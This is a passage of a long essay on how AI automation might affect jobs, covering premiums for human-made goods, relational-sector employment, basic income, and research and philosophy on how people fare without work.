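*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people judged the same work under different labels. They liked paintings less and thought them less beautiful and valuable when the label attributed them to AI, even if they could not tell AI and human works apart. Researchers found similar effects for music and for the credibility of news headlines. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person, though their answers did not commit them to paying.

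*Creative destruction* (2026) reports a different result from an experiment with a market for games. Consumers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they did not know which was which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. Telling buyers about the human effort behind a game did not make them value it more.

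These findings are compatible. The label studies keep the work identical, so they only cover cases where a person and a machine produce equally good things. In the games market, the AI's products were better, and buyers chose quality. So a human premium for paintings may not extend to products that people buy to use. Even for paintings, a large enough gap in quality or price could outweigh it.

Part of the premium for human-made goods may come from exclusivity. In an experiment by the economist Alex Imas, described in *What will be scarce?*, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. In another, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy instead of one of many, but only 21% more for an AI-made print. Imas suggests this is because anything involving AI seems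 easy to reproduce. But a beach house is exclusive too, so buyers who want something others can't have may spend their money on land instead of on people's work.

None of these experiments tested care, which employs far more people than art. Restrepo doubts that the human touch would protect even therapists' jobs. He imagines an AI that knows a patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. Some lonely patients probably would, but a parent whose child needed a diagnosis would be more likely to choose whichever was more accurate.

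### Spending on personal services

Even if the premium on each purchase is modest, the number of purchases could grow. Imas argues that as machines make goods cheaper, people will have more money left to spend on work whose value comes partly from the person doing it, such as teaching, nursing, restaurant service and live performance. He calls this the relational sector. American households in the top fifth of incomes spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

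History offers some support. As farming became more productive, Americans spent some of their gains on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas cites a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between industries to people getting richer and the rest to changes in relative prices. Starbucks has also reversed some of its automation and put more baristas in its cafes after concluding that customers missed the hospitality, although one company's experience is weak evidence about the whole economy.

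Philip Trammell, whose work on capital's rising share of income came up earlier, examines the same possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, where he calls the goods in question "human-intrinsic". In a reply to Imas, he objects that comparing today's rich and poor is a bad way to predict what everyone will buy later. The rich have hired more performers than the poor since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost nothing on live performers. Medieval lords paid minstrels because they had no recordings or cinema, and inventors have since kept giving people other things to buy.

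Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a large part of the economy. The objection still matters for workers, because AI may also invent new products much faster. Nobody yet knows whether new luxuries will need more human workers, as private tutoring does, or fewer, as a convincing virtual world might.

Customers also need money to pay for personal services. If a few owners receive most of the income, demand for these services depends on how much those owners want. One billionaire may employ dozens of people but will take only a few piano lessons a week. A basic income or equal shares of capital income would give piano teachers many more paying pupils.

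### Jobs reserved for people by law or trust

A law can reserve a job for humans regardless of what customers prefer. Voters might refuse to let a machine sentence people to prison or hold a seat in parliament. Taxes would fund these jobs, so the cost of computing would not limit their pay.

Korinek and Juelfs doubt that all such jobs would last. If AI judges made fewer errors and showed less bias, a defendant might reasonably demand one, just as human driving would be hard to defend if automated cars killed far fewer people. Elected office seems safer, since people may want a representative who shares their life and whom they can remove, even if an AI would make better decisions.

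The need for trust could protect a wider range of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion and argues that checking what machines produce will become the main limit on growth. People would still have to set goals, verify results and take legal responsibility when something went wrong. But taking responsibility might not require much time. If one engineer could sign off a hundred AI-designed bridges a year, where ten engineers used to design one, some engineers would still be needed but most would lose their jobs.

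In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job stays human as long as at least one of its essential tasks needs a person. As automation nears completion, workers' total income can shrink because fewer of these jobs remain, even if average pay in them holds steady or rises. Good salaries for the engineers who still have jobs would therefore be little evidence that most people could still earn a living.

A government could go further and slow automation across the economy to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts doing this after the fourteenth year, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. Letting automation continue, taxing the extra output and paying it to people would leave them far richer, so slowing automation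 makes sense only if having a job is worth a great deal in itself.

### How many jobs are in these niches?

The number of US jobs in these niches depends on how broadly they are defined. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll data, about 27 million people work in private education and health care and about 17 million in leisure and hospitality, together about 28% of roughly 160 million jobs. Imas puts the relational sectors at nearly 50 million jobs, or 31%.

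Those totals include hospital accountants and hotel cleaners, and few customers would pay extra for a human in those jobs. Counting only home care aides (about 4 million), registered nurses (3.3 million), school teachers (4 million) and waiters (2.3 million) gives about 8.5%. Machines could also do many of these workers' tasks, such as a nurse's paperwork. Judges, lawmakers and clergy total at most half a million, or about 0.3%.

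To employ everyone who has a job today, the niches would need to grow about threefold on the broad count and nearly twelvefold on the narrow one. Less growth would be needed if many people left paid work or shared it by working shorter weeks. Growth of this kind has happened before, but workers had to move into industries that barely existed when they started out.

### New jobs and the move from farm to factory

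In 1900 about 11.1 million Americans worked in agriculture, or 40% of the labour force. By 1980 only 3.4 million did, or 3.4% of a labour force that had grown to 99.3 million. Factories and then services absorbed the workers. An economist writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that an early basic income would have slowed this move. If the government had paid everyone enough to live modestly when tractors arrived, he writes, millions of farm workers might never have taken factory jobs, and Americans would have had fewer cars and washing machines. He makes the same point about manufacturing, where jobs fell from a peak of 19.4 million in 1979 to 12.8 million forty years later while output rose by 98%. He expects that a basic income would have kept many of the displaced workers out of the growing service industries.

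He is probably right that a UBI would have slowed the move, but it would not have stopped it. Judging by the lottery evidence, a permanent income at today's poverty line would lead about one in eight workers to quit. He also counts the washing machines that would not have been made but gives no value to the time people would have gained. A man who stayed off the assembly line to look after his children might not have considered himself worse off.

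The larger weakness is the assumption that new industries will need people. David Autor's figures on new jobs show that they have so far, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. Someone who writes instructions for an AI, for example, defines a goal, drafts a text, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of these tasks long before AI. If AI can do each of them, it can do the new job as soon as that job exists.

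Cheaper products can also increase employment in the industry that automates. The Hoover economist cites English cotton, which employed about 7,900 spinners and weavers when Richard Arkwright's spinning machine appeared and 320,000 twenty-seven years later, because cheap cloth sold in enormous quantities. He sees the same pattern in software, where job openings for engineers roughly doubled between mid-2023 and spring 2026 even as AI wrote more of the code. This works as long as each extra product still takes some human labour. If AI could write and check programs alone, software sales could rise without any new hiring.

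The Hoover economist acknowledges that he could be wrong about AI. If it did destroy a large share of jobs, he says, output would rise so much that a UBI would be easier to pay for, and the government could introduce it then. The remaining disagreement is about when to start. Starting too early takes workers away from industries that need them, but waiting too long leaves displaced people without an income while politicians argue over whether the jobs will return.

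### What a basic income would do to the pay in these niches

A basic income gives more people the money to buy personal services and allows workers to refuse jobs they dislike. Nicholson warns that the extra spending would raise prices in health, care and other parts of the relational economy, much as it could raise rents. Part of the increase in care prices would go to carers as higher pay.

A family that can rent a care robot for $12 an hour might be willing to pay $10 more for a person, or up to $22. It would hire a carer who accepts $18. If a basic income led her to want at least $25 for night shifts, the family would rent the robot instead. A second family, willing to pay $20 more for human company, would pay up to $32 and keep its carer at the higher wage.

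Pay for enjoyable work could fall. A swimming coach who needs $20 an hour to cover the rent might teach for $8 with a basic income. American lottery winners did something somewhat similar when they moved to employers with lower average pay. More children could then afford lessons, but other people who like coaching would also offer them, and pay might fall close to zero. So the best-paid human jobs might be unpleasant ones that customers refuse to leave to machines, and much of the pleasant work might stop paying a living wage.

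Wages would depend as much on how many people wanted to work as on how many customers there were. Suppose that output has doubled to $52.7 trillion, as in the earlier hypothetical, and that people spend a tenth of it on services provided by humans, while machines do everything else. If 160 million workers shared all of that money equally, each would earn about $33,000 a year. If three-quarters of them left by choice, the other 40 million would earn about $132,000 each. A generous basic income could therefore make the remaining jobs well paid, if customers kept spending the same total even as prices rose.

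Cheaper machines could still displace workers who want to keep their jobs. If the robot's price fell to $2, the second family would offer its carer no more than $22, and she would lose a job she had been happy to do for $25.

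## How do people fare without a job?

The best evidence about life without a job comes from people who don't have one, mainly the unemployed, retirees and stay-at-home parents. Basic income pilots and studies of lottery winners offer little evidence because most recipients and winners keep working.

### Marienthal

Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people who depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. Psychologists from Vienna began studying the village in late 1931, when only one family in five had a member with regular work. Most of the others lived on unemployment relief that shrank the longer they went without a job. The psychologists got to know the villagers by handing out clothes and running sewing and gymnastics classes.

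Workers had campaigned for shorter hours for decades, so Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel thought unlimited free time might be some consolation for unemployment, but in *Marienthal* they called it "a tragic gift". From a hidden window they watched 100 people walk down the main street at midday. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with one-sixth of the women. Of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch. Men asked to record their day hour by hour could account for very little of it, and one man's entry for an hour of the morning was "In the meantime midday comes around."

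The villagers also did less of what they used to enjoy. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that library loans fell by half and people stopped reading newspapers even when they were free. Political meetings emptied, while more villagers denounced one another to the authorities each year.

The women had also lost factory jobs, but Jahoda and her colleagues describe them as "merely unpaid", because cooking, mending and childcare still filled their days. Many of them wanted to go back to the factory, although they used to do the housework late at night after an eight-hour shift. Several said they missed other people's company as well as the money.

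Marienthal was a single village in a severe depression, and about sixty people, probably the most energetic, had already moved away. But the researchers don't seem to have found what they hoped to, since they had ties to Vienna's socialist movement, and many socialists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, not give up. The villagers recovered a little after the first shock, and the theatre club went from four productions in 1929 to ten in 1930.

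### Is it the job or the money?

Marie Jahoda developed these observations into a general theory, which she published in the early 1980s. People take a job to earn a living, which she called its manifest benefit. The job also has five latent benefits that nobody designed it to provide:

- a structure for the day
- contact with people outside the family
- status and identity
- regular activity
- a share in a purpose larger than one's own

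In her view, unemployment harms people mainly because they lose these five things. If she is right, replacing a laid-off worker's entire salary would leave most of the harm in place.

The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that poverty causes most of the harm of unemployment. Someone who can't pay next month's rent can't plan ahead and has little control over their life. Fryer thought people could find structure, company and purpose outside paid work, but that the unemployed are often too poor to do so. A laid-off worker on full pay could join a choir, visit friends or train for something else. If he is right, a generous basic income would prevent much of the harm.

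Marienthal's own figures partly support Fryer. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers into three groups by their attitude to the future:

| Attitude | Share of villagers | Average monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken (still optimistic and making plans) | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned (getting by on reduced wants) | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken (no longer trying) | 39% | 23 schillings |

Jahoda and her colleagues found that a difference of about five schillings a month could determine whether a family bought sugar or used saccharin, and whether the children had shoes fit for school. Energetic families may have earned a little extra, so attitude could also have affected income. But relief payments made up most families' incomes, so poverty probably explains much of the pattern. Even the unbroken families were very poor, so we can't tell from Marienthal how people would live without work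 on a comfortable income.

In *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, Creed and Macintyre (2001) tested the two theories on 248 unemployed Australians. They measured each person's wellbeing, financial strain and access to Jahoda's five benefits. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best, followed by status, time structure and shared purpose. Creed and Macintyre write in their summary that social contact and regular activity also mattered, but Chan and colleagues report in their Google DeepMind review that these two were not significant.

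Each theory seems to be partly right. But Creed and Macintyre surveyed people only once, and a depressed person may rate their finances, friendships and daily routine more harshly than others would. Everyone in the sample was also unemployed. The study can't show how much distress would remain if the financial strain went away, which is what matters for a basic income.

### Life satisfaction, mood and mental health

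Studies that follow the same people as they lose and find jobs give stronger evidence. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) pools the results of 29 such studies from rich countries. Unemployment lowered mental health and life satisfaction, and the studies it reviews find that the harm persists after accounting for lost income. The harm was greater for men, for people who had been out of work longer, and in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work.

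Part of the mental health gap between people with and without jobs exists before anyone loses one. Gedikli and colleagues found that poor wellbeing also leads to unemployment. They cite a 2009 meta-analysis by the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, in which unemployed people scored 0.54 standard deviations worse on mental health than people with jobs. But among people who became unemployed, mental health fell by only 0.19 standard deviations. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, found the same drop across 38 studies. A drop of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to worse than about 58% of it. Symptoms eased when people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as low.

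The effect of unemployment varies a lot from person to person. What Works Wellbeing (2017), a British research centre, reports that extroverts suffer less from unemployment and conscientious people suffer more. It also concludes that people don't get used to unemployment the way they do to many other life events. Some studies find a "scar", meaning that wellbeing stays lower after people return to work. Chan and colleagues cite an American study that challenged this finding with newer methods, but also a German study that used the same methods and still found lower wellbeing at least five years after people found new jobs.

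#### Unhappy with life but not with the day

Unemployed people's daily mood often holds up much better than their life satisfaction. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Respondents divided the previous day into episodes and rated how strongly they had felt emotions such as happiness and anger in each. For each episode, the researchers subtracted the average score for bad feelings from the average for good ones, then weighted the result by the episode's length.

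Unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their average mood over the day was about the same. They felt worse during the same activities, but this was offset by their spending more time on activities that people enjoy. Suppose a worker spends eight hours at work with a mood score of 3 and eight hours on other things with a score of 5, for an average of 4. An unemployed person who spends all 16 hours on those other things with a score of 4 has the same average. On Sunday, when neither of them works, the worker scores 5 and the unemployed person still scores 4. In the real data, there was likewise a gap in mood on Sundays that almost disappeared on weekdays.

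Only about 15% of the unemployed people the interviewers approached took part, and those in the lowest mood may have been the least willing. But Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, reached a more positive result with nationally representative British data. They found no clear sign that unemployed people felt worse than workers during the same activities, and work was among the least enjoyable parts of a worker's day.

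The two measures differ because people judge their lives against a standard. Someone can enjoy an afternoon in the park and still feel that a person of 40 ought to have a job. Unemployed people seem to adapt their daily lives but keep the same standard. If so, part of the harm comes from society's expectation that adults have jobs, and that expectation could change if few of them did.

### Deaths after factory closures

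Job loss can also be fatal. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used Danish registers to follow about 33,000 men who lost their jobs when their workplace closed between 1986 and 2002, and compared them with similar men whose workplaces stayed open. A closure affects healthy and unhealthy workers alike, so illness is unlikely to have caused the job loss.

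Chan and colleagues, citing the final version of the study, report that deaths were 79% higher in the year of the job loss and 11% higher twenty years on. The second figure probably covers the whole twenty years, because the 2011 version gives 36% for the first four years, 17% for the first ten and 10% for all twenty. The risk of suicide rose sharply in the first three years. Deaths from heart disease, alcohol and traffic accidents also rose, but cancer deaths did not, which fits an explanation based on stress and drinking.

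These percentages apply to a small risk. The *Study* from VATT, a Finnish economic research institute, reports 27 extra deaths over five years for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, a figure that seems to include deaths among their partners. The Danish result covers only men with steady careers, who probably had the most to lose. Many of them found other work, so the Danish study measures the effect of losing a job rather than of living without one.

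Money seems to reduce this harm but can't prevent it alone, since people suffer it even in Denmark, where benefits are generous. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which factory closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, probably because the state already covered the basics. They also review research in which job loss raised the risk of suicide less in American states with more generous unemployment benefits.

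### Retirement

Most retirees do well without a job. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to research that Chan and colleagues review. In *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (2007), the psychologist Mo Wang followed two samples of about 1,000 Americans each. For about 70%, wellbeing changed little when they retired. For another 25%, it fell and then recovered, and for about 5%, many of whom had left stressful jobs, it steadily improved. He found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, although his samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

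People who are forced to retire fare worse than those who choose to. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say that illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care forced them out, and their wellbeing falls much as it does among the unemployed. Comparing the two groups of retirees is the closest the evidence comes to comparing people who lose their work with people who give it up, because both groups are of similar age and few people expect either to work. The comparison is imperfect because someone who retires because of a bad heart might be unhappy anyway, and researchers can only partly adjust for health.

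Retirement may have drawbacks even for people who are satisfied with it. Retirees' sense of purpose falls slightly on average, though it often rises among people who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom. Memory and other mental abilities also decline. To test whether retirement was the cause, the economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries whose pension rules lead people to retire at different ages. These rules shouldn't affect memory except by changing when people stop working. People in their early sixties scored worse on memory tests where early retirement was common, and later studies in Britain and the United States also found a decline.

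If unused skills fade, someone who left work at 35 might lose more than someone who left at 62, because they would spend decades longer without a job's mental demands. Or they might lose less, because younger people are more likely to take up something equally demanding. A person who leaves a packing line to study history may well think harder than before. Nobody has measured whether people who leave work younger lose more or less.

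### Parents at home

Parents who stay at home still have plenty of work, as the women of Marienthal did. In a study of American mothers that Chan and colleagues cite, having a job mattered less to a mother's wellbeing than having the arrangement she wanted. Mothers who were at home but wanted a job had the lowest wellbeing, lower than that of mothers who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

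If this result extends to other people, those who can't find a job they want may fare worse than those who can't leave a job they don't want. But the study compares different mothers, and an unhappy mother may be more likely to want whatever she doesn't have. Most of the research is also about women, and fathers at home may face more disapproval. Married men who depend entirely on their wives' income report more distress than those who earn about half of the household's income.

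Relying on someone else's income also carries a risk that may not show up for years. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women gave up years of paid work to raise children. A basic income paid to each adult would give a parent at home some money of their own, so they would depend less on a spouse but more on the government. If the payments stopped, that income might be just as hard to replace as a spouse's.

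### How people spend the time

When Americans worked less during the recession that began in 2007, they spent about half of the lost working time on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% on housework, repairs and similar tasks. These estimates come from *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), by the economists Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis. At those rates, someone who lost a 40-hour-a-week job would spend roughly 20 more hours a week on leisure, 12 more on work around the house, and only an hour or two looking for a job. The rest would go to childcare, education, health and other activities.

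Aguiar, Hurst, Mark Bils and Kerwin Kofi Charles found in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017) that American men aged 21 to 30 had reduced their working hours more than older men since 2000. Much of their extra leisure went to video games and other recreational computing. The paper calls gaming a leisure luxury for this group, meaning that when their free time rises by 10%, their gaming time rises by more than 10%. The economists estimate that better games and computers explain about half of the increase in young men's leisure since 2004 and reduced their working hours by 1.5% to 3%.

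That estimate depends on a model of how people choose between activities, and a shortage of good jobs probably explains part of the decline too. But the young men didn't seem miserable. Their reported happiness rose in the 2000s, while older men's fell along with their employment. Many of the young men without jobs lived with their parents, who in effect paid them a small basic income. These surveys can't show, however, whether men who are content at 25 will still be content at 45 if they never start a career.

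People without jobs don't usually fill their time with art or public service. American cash recipients also used most of the time they gained for leisure. That time may still be well spent, since many workers are short of sleep, and daily mood studies suggest that people enjoy an ordinary day at home at least as much as an ordinary day at work. But the way people use their free time suggests that it won't, on its own, replace the structure and shared purpose that work provides in Jahoda's theory.

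### Why retirees and the unemployed fare so differently

Most retirees are content without a job, but many unemployed people aren't. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much choice people have, whether they find other activities that provide what a job did, and the social norms and safety nets around them. The typical retiree is better off in all these ways, so comparing the two groups can't show which matters most.

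The clearest evidence on norms comes from unemployed people who reach pension age. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a long-running German survey to follow people into retirement. Those who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before. Unemployed people became more satisfied by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, about twice the boost that newlyweds get, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. The researchers add in a VoxEU summary that their satisfaction returned to its level before the latest spell of unemployment.

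This is hard to explain with most of Jahoda's theory, because the new retirees' status had changed but they had no more structure or activity than the week before. It doesn't fit a simple version of Fryer's theory either, since they were no richer. But retirement also ends job applications and rejections, and it moves people from a benefit that officials may cut to a pension that they won't. So part of the gain may be relief. A basic income could provide the same relief, since it wouldn't require anyone to look for work.

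Unemployment also hurts less when it is common. A British study cited by Chan and colleagues found that unemployed people were less distressed if their partner, other adults in their household or many people of their sex in the region were also out of work. In Marienthal, almost everyone had lost the same job, and Jahoda and her colleagues suspected that despair would have set in at higher incomes in a place where only some people were out of work. But the benefit seems to have limits, since 39% of people in Marienthal had still given up. The Danish study also found that job loss increased deaths more where local unemployment was high, perhaps because new jobs were harder to find.

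The evidence on other activities is weaker. Older people who volunteer for an hour or two a week tend to have better health and more purpose, though healthier people may be more likely to volunteer. What Works Wellbeing found that regular religious attendance reduced the harm of unemployment, but found little evidence that volunteering did. Volunteering may feel different to someone who would rather be paid, and it may give little comfort to people who are behind on the rent.

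Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but "highly insufficient", because it replaces only a job's pay. That is plausible for people who lose jobs they wanted to keep, at least while most of their neighbours still work, but less convincing for people who choose to leave. Most retirees receive little more than a regular payment, yet they find company and a routine by themselves. The review leaves out basic income trials because most participants were working or needed to work.

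### Who most resembles someone living on a UBI?

The best comparison for people who leave work by choice is retirees who wanted to retire. Both have a secure income that doesn't depend on looking for work, and both could probably have stayed in their jobs. Judging by these retirees, most people who chose to leave would feel about as satisfied as before, a minority would struggle for a year or two, and some would be happier. But retirees have usually finished a career, and a healthy 35-year-old who stopped working would get less approval than they do, at least at first.

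People who lost their jobs to machines would be more like the unemployed, but with less poverty and no pressure to apply for jobs. The Germans who went from unemployment to a pension are probably the best guide to how they would fare. Those Germans had wanted work and not found it, then received a secure income while society stopped expecting them to work. Displaced workers might recover much of their lost satisfaction if a UBI changed both their income and the expectation that they work, but they would probably recover less if it changed only their income. The Germans were also close to the age when their friends were retiring, while a displaced worker of 40 might see friends advance in their careers for another 25 years.

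Stay-at-home parents are a good guide to how people would fare if they spent their days on care. None of these groups shows what happens when most people in a rich society have no job. The shame of not having a job would probably fade, but people who wanted one would have little hope of getting it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who would never have a job, since almost everyone in these studies had worked or expected to. The psychologists in Marienthal invited older children and young adults to write about how they saw their future, with a new pair of trousers as the prize. Only fifteen people entered. The five apprentices described specific plans. One, a tailor's apprentice, wanted to work for some years, take a cutting course and eventually run his own business. The others wrote in general terms about socialism or a better world and said nothing about their own lives.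 Fifteen essays from a starving village are very weak evidence, and the apprentices had prospects that the others lacked. But a society where people didn't need to work would have to give its young people some other reason to make plans.

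## Would life lack meaning if nobody needed to work?

Surveys of retirees and unemployed people record how they feel about their lives, but philosophers also ask whether a contented person's life can lack meaning. A night nurse may keep dozens of patients alive and still feel that her life has no point. Conversely, in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer has rewired his mind to delight in carving chair legs, and he still delights in it after making hundreds of thousands of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses Peer in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after machines have solved every practical problem. Calum Chace explains in a review that Peer no longer feels bored, although his life is just as boring as before.

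The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks a life is meaningful only if the person is passionate about what they do and others can recognise it as valuable. On that view, the nurse lacks the passion and Peer's chair legs lack the value. Someone who thinks meaning is only a feeling would say Peer's life is meaningful.

In a recent American poll cited by Chan and colleagues, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Some may have meant that people without jobs feel worse, which the research on unemployment largely supports. Others may have meant that living on a monthly payment would be less worthwhile even if it felt fine, which happiness surveys can't test.

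### How much would people still have to do?

The question also changes with how much machines take over. Bostrom separates shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which people's efforts outside work become unnecessary too. Both go further than a basic income in an economy that still has jobs.

| Situation | What still depends on people's effort |
|---|---|
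| A basic income, with jobs still available | Nearly everything that does now. A doctor who can afford to stop still has patients who need her. |
| Shallow redundancy | People's own bodies, minds and relationships. They still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn French. |
| Deep redundancy | Almost nothing, except things whose value depends on who does them. |

Where jobs remain, people who live on a basic income can be as useful as they like. A retired maths teacher who tutors for free still helps children pass their exams. Shallow redundancy takes much of that usefulness away from volunteers as well as employees. If software teaches maths better than she can, her pupils don't need her, even for free. So voluntary work, a common suggestion for how people without jobs could find purpose, is a good answer under a basic income but a much weaker one under full automation.

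### Arguments that something would be lost

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt feared that automation would create "a society of laborers without labor", and thought nothing could be worse. She divides what people do into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking dinner or washing sheets, keeps life going but leaves nothing behind. Work makes things that last, such as a table or a poem. Action is what people say and do among equals, above all in politics. Modern societies, she argues, have come to value activities only as labour, so that even a prime minister thinks of the office as a job, and a poem that earns nothing is a hobby. Machines would therefore free people for higher activities that they had forgotten.

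Arendt's conclusion depends on her claim that people have forgotten the activities that would make freedom from labour worthwhile. If they still care about politics, art or friendship for their own sake, or could learn to, losing their labour would be a gain. Arendt thought the desire to escape toil was as old as recorded history.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue more narrowly that automation opens "achievement gaps", which matter because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful. They suggest that an achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, when the person brought it about by more than luck, when it took more effort or sacrifice, and when they did it freely. A lottery winner has not achieved her fortune, because buying a ticket contributes so little to winning. Automation leaves people about as free to choose as before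 but weakens the other three conditions. A mechanic who maintains car-building robots is like a band's road crew, whose work matters less than the music. A warehouse picker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm needs no foresight. Even the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not work out its winning moves.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates two claims in this argument. The first, that automation closes off some achievements, is hard to deny. The second, that it reduces achievement overall, assumes that automation destroys more chances for achievement than it creates, which Danaher and Nyholm don't defend. A student who could never have paid a film crew, for example, might now make a film with AI. Scripter also thinks the warehouse picker's real complaint is a lack of autonomy, which a manager could relieve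 without removing the machine.

In an economy where machines did every job, the stronger claim would be true of paid work almost by definition. But a man who restores an old boat in his garden meets all of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions without being paid. He would lose something only under deeper redundancy, when a machine could restore the boat overnight. The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, whom Scripter cites, add that full automation of work would also take away the chance to try. Nobody could seriously set out to cure a disease, for example, if a machine were about to cure it.

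In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog identify four goods that people get from jobs, which overlap with Jahoda's list: excellence at something, contribution to society, community, and recognition. People could find all of these elsewhere, but most adults spend so much time at work that few have a realistic chance to, so Gheaus and Herzog consider it unjust that some jobs offer these goods and others don't. This is a strong argument against bad jobs, but a weaker one that a basic income would harm people, because those who left work would have time to look for these goods elsewhere. Contribution would be the hardest of the four to replace if machines met everyone's needs.

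#### Being needed

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, objects to basic income in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025) because she thinks people are safer when others depend on them. An employer who relies on a welder has a reason to treat her well, and the welder feels more secure because someone would miss her skill. People who only receive payments give nobody that reason, so they become expendable, at least to a tyrant. A government short of money could also cut them off. Bryson would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions, so that more people can afford to hire one another.

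Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, has a similar worry about power. He thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may fail once that need disappears. He seems right about bargaining power. But if machines could do the welding for less, a higher minimum wage would not restore that power, and it would give the employer another reason to buy a machine.

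The claim that people get their standing from being needed is weaker. Slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved but gave them no standing, while a severely disabled adult who has never had a job can have full rights and a family who adores him. Pay is also a poor sign of who depends on whom, since a toddler needs her father, who isn't paid to look after her, far more than most firms need their accountant.

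### The case against the work ethic

In the essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined workers who make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day. Someone invents a method that lets them make twice as many in the same time. The world already has enough pins, so in a sensible society everyone would work four hours a day. Instead they all go on working eight hours, there are too many pins, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. Total leisure is the same as it would be with a four-hour day, but half the workers have all of it and can't afford to enjoy it.

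Russell believed that the powerful had taught everyone else to see work as a duty because the powerful lived off that work. He recommended a four-hour workday and admitted that people who had worked long hours all their lives would be bored if they suddenly stopped, which he blamed on their education and exhaustion. He thought city people watched films and football because their jobs used up their energy, and that with more leisure they would again enjoy pleasures in which they took part. OpenResearch's recipients give this prediction little support, since they had slightly more free time and did not use it to exercise or improve themselves. But they gained only one or two hours a week, compared with the twenty that a four-hour day would free up, and had none of the schooling that Russell wanted.

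Kathi Weeks, an American political theorist, makes a more radical case in *The Problem with Work* (2011). Campaigners for better jobs usually accept that people ought to find fulfilment at work, and she thinks this strengthens the belief that keeps employees obedient. She supports a basic income and a six-hour day partly because such demands make people imagine a life that doesn't revolve around a job. She also refuses to defend shorter hours as a way to give people more time for their families, since that would replace one duty with another. In her view, the misery of the unemployed is partly a product of the work ethic. This fits well with the Germans who became more satisfied when they went from unemployment to retirement, but less well with the women of Marienthal, who missed the company at the factory, because people can be lonely without having a work ethic.

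#### Are many jobs pointless already?

If many jobs are useless, as the anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), losing them would take little real purpose from the world. He defined a bullshit job as one so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it can't justify it, though they have to pretend otherwise. His examples include receptionists who sit at a desk so that a company looks important, and staff who write reports nobody reads. His evidence included a 2015 British poll in which 37% of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

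Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, tested Graeber's theory with the European Working Conditions Surveys from 2005 to 2015. Only about one worker in twenty said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, according to the University of Birmingham, and the share had fallen over the decade. These workers were not especially concentrated in the occupations Graeber had in mind. Soffia and her colleagues blame bad management for much of the feeling of uselessness. They note that some writers had used Graeber's claim that 30–60% of work is pointless to argue that the working week could easily be cut drastically. Their results make that much less likely.

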